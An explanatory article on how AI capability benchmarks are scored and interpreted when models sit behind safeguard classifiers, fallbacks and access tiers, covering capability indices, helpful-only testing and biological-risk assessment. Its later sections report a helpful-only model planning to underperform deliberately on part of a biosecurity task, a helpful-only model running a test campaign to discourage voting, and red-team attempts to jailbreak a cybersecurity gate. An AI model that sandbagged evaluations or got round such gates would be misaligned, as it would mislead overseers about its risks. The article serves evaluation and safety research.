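# Capability evaluation of AI models deployed behind safeguards and access tiers

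## What a benchmark score measures and how access to a model is gated

Capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do. It mainly uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, buyers and governments use the scores to compare models. Scores have become harder to interpret because some models now come in several forms. The general public uses the model through automatic filters that block certain topics or pass them to a weaker model, while vetted users get the same model with fewer filters. A single published score may therefore fit one group of users well and another badly. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released by the AI company Anthropic, share one set of weights (the numbers that training produces) but have different filters.

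### How a tester produces a score

GPQA Diamond is a convenient benchmark to start with because it has so few parts: 198 science questions at graduate level, each with four possible answers. The tester wraps each question in a prompt, a standard text that tells the model how to answer. The tester also fixes the settings, such as the temperature (how much chance enters into the choice of each word) and the reasoning effort (how long the model works before it answers). A grader then marks each reply. For GPQA a few lines of code are enough, since they only have to find the chosen letter and compare it with the key. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against a set of tests, and benchmarks with open-ended answers often use a second language model as the judge. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, testers usually put each question several times and take the mean:

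score = correct answers ÷ (questions × attempts per question)

Testers carry out these steps in different ways. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared four popular code libraries for GPQA Diamond and found that each used a different prompt, with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When the group varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the average score moved between 74% and 80%. Chance can explain a spread of that size, because a score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points from the number of questions alone.

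That error matters only if the score is used to estimate performance beyond the benchmark. With enough attempts, a tester can learn almost exactly how well a model does on these 198 questions, but how well it would do on graduate science questions in general stays uncertain because 198 is a small sample. NIST, the US standards institute, has applied a regression method to results from 22 models on three benchmarks, and in many cases the method measured this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

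The tester's choices affect the score more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. An agent needs a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifted results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the company changed scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, because the old one ran into 2.7 times as many timeouts at one effort level. Even with the same scaffold and effort level, Anthropic measured 83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the leaderboard's maintainer had measured 81%.

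Evaluators also choose how to combine repeated attempts into a score. If a model solves a task in half of its attempts, its mean score is 0.50. Under the pass@5 rule, which gives credit if any of five attempts succeeds, its expected score is about 0.97. The mean suits a user who will ask once, while pass@5 suits one who can check several answers and keep the best. For this reason, *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators pick the rule that fits their purpose and document it.

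A score also depends on the serving route, which is the provider, precision, limits and settings through which a request reaches the model. Epoch AI ran the same open models through many hosting companies and got different scores. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and on one route the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so all three levels performed alike. In that experiment, Epoch AI counted every unresolved error as a wrong answer. Some testers now also count requests blocked by a filter as wrong.

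### The underlying model and the deployed system

The same product name can refer to an underlying model or a deployed system. The underlying model is the trained weights alone. The deployed system is what a user reaches, and it combines the underlying model with filters, routing, instructions, settings and hosting. Testers only ever run deployed systems, even when they use a private one inside the developer's offices with every filter off. A claim about the underlying model is therefore inferred from these runs, and its strength depends on how much the other parts of the system interfered with the results.

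The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice by the aim of the test. Its guidance does not cover testing the safeguards themselves, so ordinary capability tests should record whether safeguards were on, even when the tester has no interest in safety.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. These two groups of users are access tiers, meaning that they get the same underlying model with different gates. A gate consists of a safeguard classifier, which is a separate AI system that flags requests or answers on restricted topics, and a rule for what happens when it flags one.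 Anthropic also announced a tier for selected biology researchers that removes the biology and chemistry gate but keeps the cybersecurity gate. Each combination of model and gates is a separate deployed system, and a score from one does not automatically apply to the others.

Anthropic ran tests with safeguards both on and off. To assess risk, it ran the cybersecurity evaluations on Mythos 5 with safeguards off, because it wanted to know what the underlying model could do. For many office-work and coding benchmarks, it published Fable 5 results with the production gates on. The standard Mythos 5 score was the mean of five trials at maximum reasoning effort with default sampling.

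### What happens to a flagged request

At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's new classifiers covered three areas. In cybersecurity, they covered exploiting software flaws and other offensive work. In biology and chemistry, they caught most requests. The third area was distillation, the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing model. The June 11 revision of the system card adds a fourth area, work that could accelerate frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train very large models. Anthropic had at first handled that topic by altering the model's capabilities while it ran, but switched to a visible fallback within two days.

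For cybersecurity, detection works in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numerical states it produces as it processes text. Suspicious traffic then goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the gate closes. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the classifiers flag a band of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that this band is much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A flag is therefore weak evidence that a request was dangerous, and even a benchmark question on ordinary cell biology can trigger one.

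What happens to a flagged request depends on the surface, meaning the product or interface through which the user reaches the model. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request automatically goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable Claude model at the time, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. This switch is called a fallback. The coding tool Claude Code also switched automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a log event separate from the text of the answer.

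On the API, the programming interface that developers and most testers use, the default is to block the request, so the user gets no answer. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a normal response, with no error code, that carries the label "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the block comes before any output, the content is empty. A testing program that checks only for errors will pass this empty reply to the grader, which will mark it wrong, as if the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

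Developers can opt in to a server-side fallback. They name up to three other models in the request, and when a classifier stops Fable 5, the API runs the same request on the next model in the list and names the one that answered. Several details affect test results:

- Only a classifier triggers the fallback. If the service is overloaded, the error stands. Anthropic also distinguishes classifier blocks from cases in which the model itself declines a request because of its training.
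- A flag can come in the middle of an answer. If the text is streaming to the user, the fallback model continues from the partial answer; otherwise it starts afresh.
- After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. One flag early in a long task may determine which model does the rest of it.
- In June 2026 the option did not exist for batch requests or on three outside cloud services, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, where developers had to arrange the retry on their own side.

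Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has an option to name a fallback model for requests that a classifier blocks. Without it, Inspect records a refusal, so a tester's results can depend on one line of configuration. This did not affect the Glasswing partners because Mythos 5 does not include these classifiers, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

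By December 2026, with Fable 5.2 on the market, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists a newer model, Opus 5, as the fallback for biology and frontier AI development, and the older Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked with no fallback. App users can turn off automatic switching, so that a flag pauses the conversation instead. The API still blocks flagged requests by default, but developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category, according to the later version of its *Refusals and fallback*.

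### Three ways to score a flagged task

When a gate flags a task, the tester still has to enter a number in the results table. Let f be the share of tasks that the gate flags, a the success rate on unflagged tasks, and b the success rate on flagged tasks after the fallback. Testers use three conventions, shown here for an invented benchmark with a = 0.90, b = 0.70 and f = 0.40.

| Score | Rule for flagged tasks | Formula | Example |
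|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Count the fallback's answer | (1 − f)a + fb | 0.82 |
| Strict | Count as a failure | (1 − f)a | 0.54 |
| Unflagged-only | Leave out | a | 0.90 |

In an example with 100 tasks, the gates flag 40. The tested model solves 54 of the other 60, and the fallback model solves 28 of the 40 flagged tasks. The blended score is 82 out of 100, the strict score is 54 out of 100, and the unflagged-only score is 54 out of 60.

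All three scores correctly describe the same run, but they apply to different users. The blended score applies to someone using the apps, where the fallback is automatic. The strict score applies to a developer who calls the API without setting up a fallback. The unflagged-only score applies to someone whose work never touches the restricted topics, if the unflagged tasks resemble that work. The blended score exceeds the strict score by fb, here 0.28, which comes entirely from the fallback model. The unflagged-only score exceeds the blended score by f(a − b), here 0.08. This gap shrinks as the fallback model improves, so a heavily gated system with a strong fallback can have a blended score close to that of an ungated system.

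The underlying model's score is (1 − f)a + fc, where c is its success rate on the flagged tasks without the gates. No formula in the table gives this score. In the example, it would be 0.92 if c were 0.95, and 0.82 if c were 0.70. The unflagged-only score matches it only when c equals a, that is, when the flagged tasks are exactly as hard for the model as the rest. There is little reason to expect this, because the gates flag tasks by topic. A tester without access to Mythos 5 could not measure c.

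The meaning of b also changes in long agent tasks. If the gate triggers partway through, the fallback model continues work that the stronger model began, and b is then the success rate of the two models together.

Evaluators have reported Fable 5's scores in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, and Anthropic both tested the model with the fallback on and published blended scores. Vals AI, another testing company, also used Opus 4.8 as the fallback but published strict scores beside the blended ones in *Claude Fable 5*, and again in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), its September evaluation of the successor model. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, compared models on unflagged tasks and on the full set. Two tables that both list "Claude Fable 5" may therefore contain different quantities.

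### Why a low average can hide a high rate on one topic

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and on 2% in GDPval-AA, its benchmark of everyday professional work. According to The Batch, Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, a benchmark in which the model must build working attacks on a browser component, the gates flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

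These figures are compatible because an average flag rate depends on the mix of topics. If topic t makes up a share w of all use and has its own flag rate, the overall rate is the sum over topics:

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Suppose that 3% of sessions concern restricted topics, and the gates flag 98% of those sessions and 1% of all others. The overall flag rate is then 0.03 × 0.98 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 3.9%. A security engineer who works on restricted topics would be flagged in almost every session, and a novelist almost never. The overall rate is a fair summary of the whole customer base but nearly useless to a biologist, because an average below 5% puts no limit on the rate for a topic that makes up less than 5% of use.

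Flag rates also depend on the unit counted. Anthropic counted sessions and Artificial Analysis counted tasks, but a classifier checks every request, along with the files and search results that the model reads, so a longer task gives it more chances to flag something. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a flag, a 50-step task would have about a 40% chance of at least one flag. Real flags are surely not independent, since a task about malware stays about malware, but length still matters. On ExploitBench, the flag came after 27 turns on average. A flag rate from short chats is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in long agent work, even on the same topic.

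A tester can thus report a blended, strict or unflagged-only figure, either for all topics together or for one. The best choice depends on what the evaluation is for. One view is that abilities in different fields are so closely correlated that a single overall score is the best summary of a model. Another is that testers should measure the underlying model with its safeguards off, because only that shows what the model can do and what risks it carries. A third is that testers should measure the deployed system as each group of users receives it, including gates and fallbacks, because nobody can use capability that a gate withholds.

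## The case for one overall capability score

The case for a single score starts with the fact that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models scored on both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Similar subject matter explains little of this, since the median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

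In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, general intelligence, to explain it. Applied to AI, the idea is that each model has a level of general capability that nobody can observe directly and that every benchmark measures imperfectly. If that is right, a buyer can largely judge how well a model handles tax law from its overall level.

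An overall score is also less noisy than a score on a narrow topic, because it draws on more questions. Suppose a model would get 70% of all possible tax-law questions right, and a tester has 20 such questions. The standard error of the score is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or about 10 percentage points, so two equally good models will often score 10 points or more apart by chance. With 2,000 questions, the error falls to about 1 point. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about difficulty: a test with few questions at a given level of capability gives noisy results at that level.

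An overall score has little noise of this kind, but it has an error of its own, because a model may be better or worse at tax law than its general level implies. Call the standard deviation of that difference τ. For a topic test with n questions and a true success rate p, the overall score gives the better estimate when

τ² < p(1 − p) ÷ n

With p = 0.7 and τ = 7 points, the overall score is more accurate than any tax-law test of fewer than about 43 questions. Seven points is a realistic figure for whole benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, hid known benchmark scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. If the errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 7. But large errors were more common than a bell curve implies, and a narrow topic may differ more from the general level than a whole benchmark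 does. Both considerations lower the break-even number of questions, though a ten-question test would probably still be less accurate than the overall score.

### A weighted average: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The simplest way to build an overall score is to average benchmark results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's index, which combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories.

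| Category (25% each) | Benchmarks and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Artificial Analysis runs every benchmark itself, with the same prompting strategy for all models, and runs each task between one and five times. Most benchmarks yield a share of tasks solved, which can go straight into the average. AA-Briefcase, a set of long business projects, instead yields an Elo rating, computed from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. To convert it, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1000 becomes 0.25, and because AA-Briefcase counts for 15% of the index, it adds 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points.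 For AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 open questions, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%.

The last step is to take a weighted average of the category scores. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Their mean is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0. An average can hide large differences between categories. For example, this model scores about three times as high on knowledge work as on science. Weighting the categories equally is a judgement about what matters, and a laboratory choosing a model for physics problems would weight them differently.

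### A latent-trait model: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Averaging scores is only fair if every model has taken the same tests. Over several years that is impossible, because old benchmarks become too easy and testers replace them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models that took different tests by estimating how hard each benchmark is. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Anson Ho and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

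The model predicts a score from three numbers:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the capability of the AI model, which is its ECI.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as C.
- α is the slope of the benchmark, which sets how fast scores rise as C passes D.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4: ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 would be 4.6 points above that difficulty. For ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.97, and e^(−0.97) is 0.38, so the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.38, or 72%. The same steps give 59% for WeirdML.

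The slope also determines which models a benchmark can distinguish. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and needs about 35 more to do so on WeirdML. A steep benchmark therefore separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty very well, but gives almost no information about the rest, which all score near 0% or 100%.

Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that best reproduce the table of observed scores. If models X and Y were both tested on one benchmark, and Y and Z on another, Y's results link the two benchmarks, so the fit can place X and Z on one scale even though they share no benchmark. The fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the mean with a 90% interval. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The fit does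 not use release dates or computing power.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI is therefore meaningful only relative to other ECIs. As a rough guide, Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

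The whole approach assumes that each model has a single value of C, so a model that is very good at coding and poor at chemistry still gets one number. The *FAQ* says that highly specialised models may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for software engineering and mathematics, and Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance.

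### How much one factor explains

Researchers test the assumption by finding the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the largest share of the differences between models. If 12 benchmarks were unrelated, the best combination would account for little more than a twelfth of the differences, but actual shares are far higher. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of July 2026, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used results from the same company. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used scores for models released from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the data behind the ECI.

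| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first factor | What the second factor separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% | No second factor stood out from chance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | No second factor stood out from chance |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% | Long texts and coding from web search and competition maths |
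| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | School maths and coding from harder maths and science |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Drawn from 39 | About 50% | Agent tasks from vision and advanced maths |

The range from 50% to 90% probably comes more from the choice of benchmarks than from the models, since one number seems to cover less when the tests are more varied. Krakauer's five tests are all text questions or short programs. Epoch AI's set also includes video, computer use and a factory-building game, and many of its scores were missing and had to be estimated.

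Predicting scores left out of the analysis is a harder test. Zhu hid one benchmark of professional or agent work at a time and predicted models' scores on it from their average on the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81% with simple linear methods, but did worse than the average with methods based on decision trees. Predictions from the average were typically off by 0.47 standard deviations. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is over 9 points, enough to reverse the order of two models with similar overall scores.

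Zeng and Papailiopoulos assembled a larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with only 23% of the cells filled. Two numbers per model predicted the hidden scores best, and adding a third made the predictions worse. The first number was general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rose with it. The second had little to do with strength, and the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked above GPT-5.5 on it. In another test, results on just five benchmarks predicted the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.9 points.

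The analyses differ on the second factor. In Epoch AI's data, it was barely larger than chance would produce. Anthropic made all the models that scored highest on it, hence the name "Claudiness". These models were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, probably because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and the skill did not carry over to everything else.

That finding bears on why scores correlate at all, for which Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the skills are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. Benchmark tables look about the same either way, but the difference matters to anyone who relies on an index, because a contingent correlation lasts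 only as long as developers keep treating every field alike. Krakauer found a hint that the correlation may be weakening. On four benchmarks, the first factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, though the later group has only four models, too few to settle the question.

Differences in release date also inflate the correlations. Newer models beat older ones on almost everything, so any two benchmarks will rank models similarly if the models are far enough apart in age. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for half of the variation in the main factor. Controlling for release date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 75% to 60%, although the uncertainty range included no drop. A buyer usually chooses among models released within a few months of each other, so an index is probably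 less informative for that choice than the shares in the table suggest.

### What the indices are used for

Indices work best for comparisons over long periods, where the models' age is part of what the user wants to measure. Epoch AI used the ECI to compare how long successive models held first place. GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. No single benchmark could have supported that comparison for long. The same statistics can also save developers money when they test the many intermediate versions of a model during training, because they can run a few cheap benchmarks and estimate the results of the others.

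In April 2026, with the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began to track its own version of the ECI for its risk assessments. It fitted the index to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To test whether AI was speeding up AI research, Anthropic plotted the scores of its record-setting models against time, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the first line ended. A ratio near 1 would have been good evidence against any acceleration. A higher ratio needs an explanation, so Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers.

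The company also listed weaknesses in the method. Few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide margin of error. Another equally reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score.

By September, Anthropic had three more scores: 159.5 for Mythos 5, 160.7 for Opus 5 and 162.0 for Mythos 5.1. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1, 158.2 to 169.0, contained the other two estimates, so the index could not establish which model was best. It was more useful for tracking the trend, because the new models were about as far above the earlier trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic interpreted this as a single jump with no further acceleration. That supported its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, though Anthropic gave more weight to its staff's daily experience with the model.

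### The argument from rarity

Supporters of a single score can also argue that gates affect too few people to matter. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. One number would then serve for both products and nearly all users. The remaining users might not lose much either. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 60 points to Fable 5 with its fallback and 56 to Opus 4.8 alone, on an earlier version of the index.

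But a virologist should expect Opus 4.8 to answer most of her questions, so a rate averaged over sessions doesn't apply to her. The four-point gap doesn't show how much she loses either, because it is an average over many kinds of task and the gap in virology could be much larger.

Gates also break the correlation between scores on which the index depends. Scores correlate because training has so far raised most abilities together, but a gate is added after training and acts on requests according to their topic. For a hypothetical biology benchmark with the same difficulty and slope as ARC-AGI, the formula predicts that a model with an ECI of 160 will score 96%. If a gate blocks every question, the model scores zero, and no single value of C can fit both that zero and high scores in coding. Including the benchmark makes the model look worse at coding than it is. If the benchmark is left out,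 the index predicts a biology score that no user of the gated version will get. The argument from noise fails here too, because a test of 20 biology questions has a standard error of 10 points and would easily detect a gap of 96.

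## The case for testing the model without its safeguards

A filter that blocks every biology question doesn't reduce the biology knowledge in the model. Risk assessors want to measure that knowledge to estimate what a determined person could do with the model if the filters failed, changed or were removed.

Developers sometimes loosen filters. Fable 5's filters stopped users from searching source code for security flaws, but three months later Anthropic allowed such searches for all users of Fable 5.1 because they mostly help defenders. Filters can also fail. Anthropic describes getting past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter as extremely difficult but not impossible. Someone who stole the model's weights would have no reason to run the filters. Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biology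 abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not think such states were currently prioritizing this.

The argument can be put as a rough product:

risk = chance of getting past the safeguards × harm the underlying model makes possible

A test of the gated system measures the combined effect of the model's capability and its safeguards. Suppose models A and B both solve 2% of a set of dangerous tasks with filters, but without them A would solve 90% and B only 5%. A broken filter would matter far more for A. An assessor who measures capability and safeguards separately can see this difference.

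Refusals trained into the model cause a similar problem, because graders usually mark them as wrong answers. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training. In one test, Anthropic told a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to run a simulated social media campaign to discourage voting. Its median score was 29.5 out of 32, while the fully trained model refused the task.

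Partial refusal is harder to notice than complete refusal. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images, Anthropic measured 0.56 for a helpful-only Mythos 5, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. If the model had refused about 60% of the questions, and those were of typical difficulty, it would have scored about 0.56 × 0.4 = 0.22 and appeared level with the experts.

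### Which version Anthropic tested

Mythos 5 without gates is still trained to refuse, so it is not a helpful-only model. Anthropic chose which version to use for each test.

| Evaluation | Version tested | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trials on biological and chemical weapons; automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | The final model tended to refuse |
| Automated tests relevant to novel biological weapons | Final Mythos 5 and 5.1 | Refusals did not lower the scores |
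| Cyberattack skills | Mythos 5 and 5.1, safeguards off | Shows the underlying capability, and what approved cybersecurity users get |
| Automated AI research tasks | Final Mythos 5 | The tasks rarely cause refusals |
| Influence campaigns | Helpful-only Mythos 5.1 | Shows raw capability |
| Resistance to hidden instructions in documents and web pages | Fable 5.1 with fallback | Matches what most users get |

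The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is inconsistent about which snapshot was used in the biology tests. According to its summary, all the risk evaluations used the final snapshot, but the detailed section reports several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

Removing a model's refusals may also change other things about it. Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 with the final model, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be similar. It suspected that some weaknesses in scientific reasoning were more pronounced in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which modestly lowered its confidence in the results.

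A helpful-only model may also refuse tasks or deliberately underperform. Anthropic had another model screen 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for this behavior, and staff reviewed the nine most suspicious. In six of them, the helpful-only model had considered refusing but then tried to do the task. In two more, it planned not to try very hard at one part of a biosecurity task. Anthropic found no clear loss of quality in the answers and judged that its conclusions still held. A similar check of 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1 found no sign of deliberate underperformance that would have affected the results.

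### How Anthropic judged biological risk

Anthropic assesses each model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

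In judging Mythos 5, Anthropic used automated tests but gave more weight to red teaming and uplift trials, which involve people. In red teaming, specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model and rated what they received. In uplift trials, participants attempted a task with the model so that assessors could judge how much it helped. In one such trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model, while three others had only the internet. The chemists with the model did significantly better, but with ten participants the size of the benefit is very uncertain. In a biological trial with five teams of three, expert reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

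Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it did not claim to have proved this. Earlier models had already come too close to the threshold for Anthropic to rule out those capabilities, and it would have needed compelling evidence to treat a stronger model as safer.

Deciding whether the model reached CB-2 was harder. The strongest evidence that it might came from a defensive exercise in which six biologists were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outscored every team with one. All the teams used the model, so graders had to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Their estimates averaged 72.5 working days.

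Six teams are too few to measure the value of expertise. If expertise made no difference and every ranking were equally likely, non-specialists would take both top places one time in five. The result is consistent with the model having closed the gap between specialists and non-specialists, but it does not rule out a modest advantage for specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists finished slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

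Anthropic decided that neither model crossed CB-2. Reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced truly new ideas, that it went ahead with plans after noticing flaws in them, and that it underestimated how errors add up over a long project. The company had not tested the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it could not directly assess whether they would work. It called the catastrophic risk from new weapons low but very uncertain, and higher than for any previous model.

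The tests without safeguards showed that Mythos 5 was close to CB-2 but had not crossed it. Because it was so close, Anthropic added the gate on advanced biology to Fable 5 and planned the tier for selected biology researchers. Testing Fable 5 with the gate already in place could not have shown whether the gate was needed.

### What official rules and company frameworks require

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August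 2, 2025, and enforcement was due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask developers to use the best available methods of elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. These methods include extra computing time, better tools and further training. Testers should at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model. A developer cannot meet that standard by asking each question only once when the model refuses to answer half of them.

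The chapter treats safeguards as something to test separately. Developers should check whether their safeguards work as planned, how well they hold up under attack, and whether they are likely to become less effective. After release, outside evaluators should also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluations. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

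Company frameworks take a similar approach. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for capability tests on model versions that almost never refuse, and has separate reports for capabilities and safeguards. Under Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses to meet both the EU Code and a Californian law on advanced AI, outside evaluators may test a model with its refusal training, without it, or both ways.

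For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also measured what share of harmful requests the cybersecurity gate caught and how much legitimate defensive work it blocked. It hired outside testers to attack the gate. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock most or all restricted tasks.

Each outside organisation that holds a model without its safeguards adds to the risk that it will leak. In September 2026, in its account of prompt-injection tests by the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic announced that external evaluations must now run with its blocking classifiers on. If the company applies this rule to tests of dangerous capabilities too, outsiders will be able to check the safeguards but not how the model scores without them, which determines whether the safeguards are needed. They would have to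 rely on the developer's own report of those scores.

### Why an ungated score can still be too low

Turning the safeguards off removes one cause of low scores but leaves several others. A model that completes a dangerous task in a fair test has the capability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or a more skilled user. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence of a capability than a low score is of its absence.

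The system cards contain several examples:

- On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack, a message telling the model to keep trying raised the average from 10.44 to 10.75 for Mythos 5, and from 11.80 to 12.61 for Mythos 5.1.
- On one virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and the older Mythos Preview 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the grader rewarded, and did not think the newer model was less capable.
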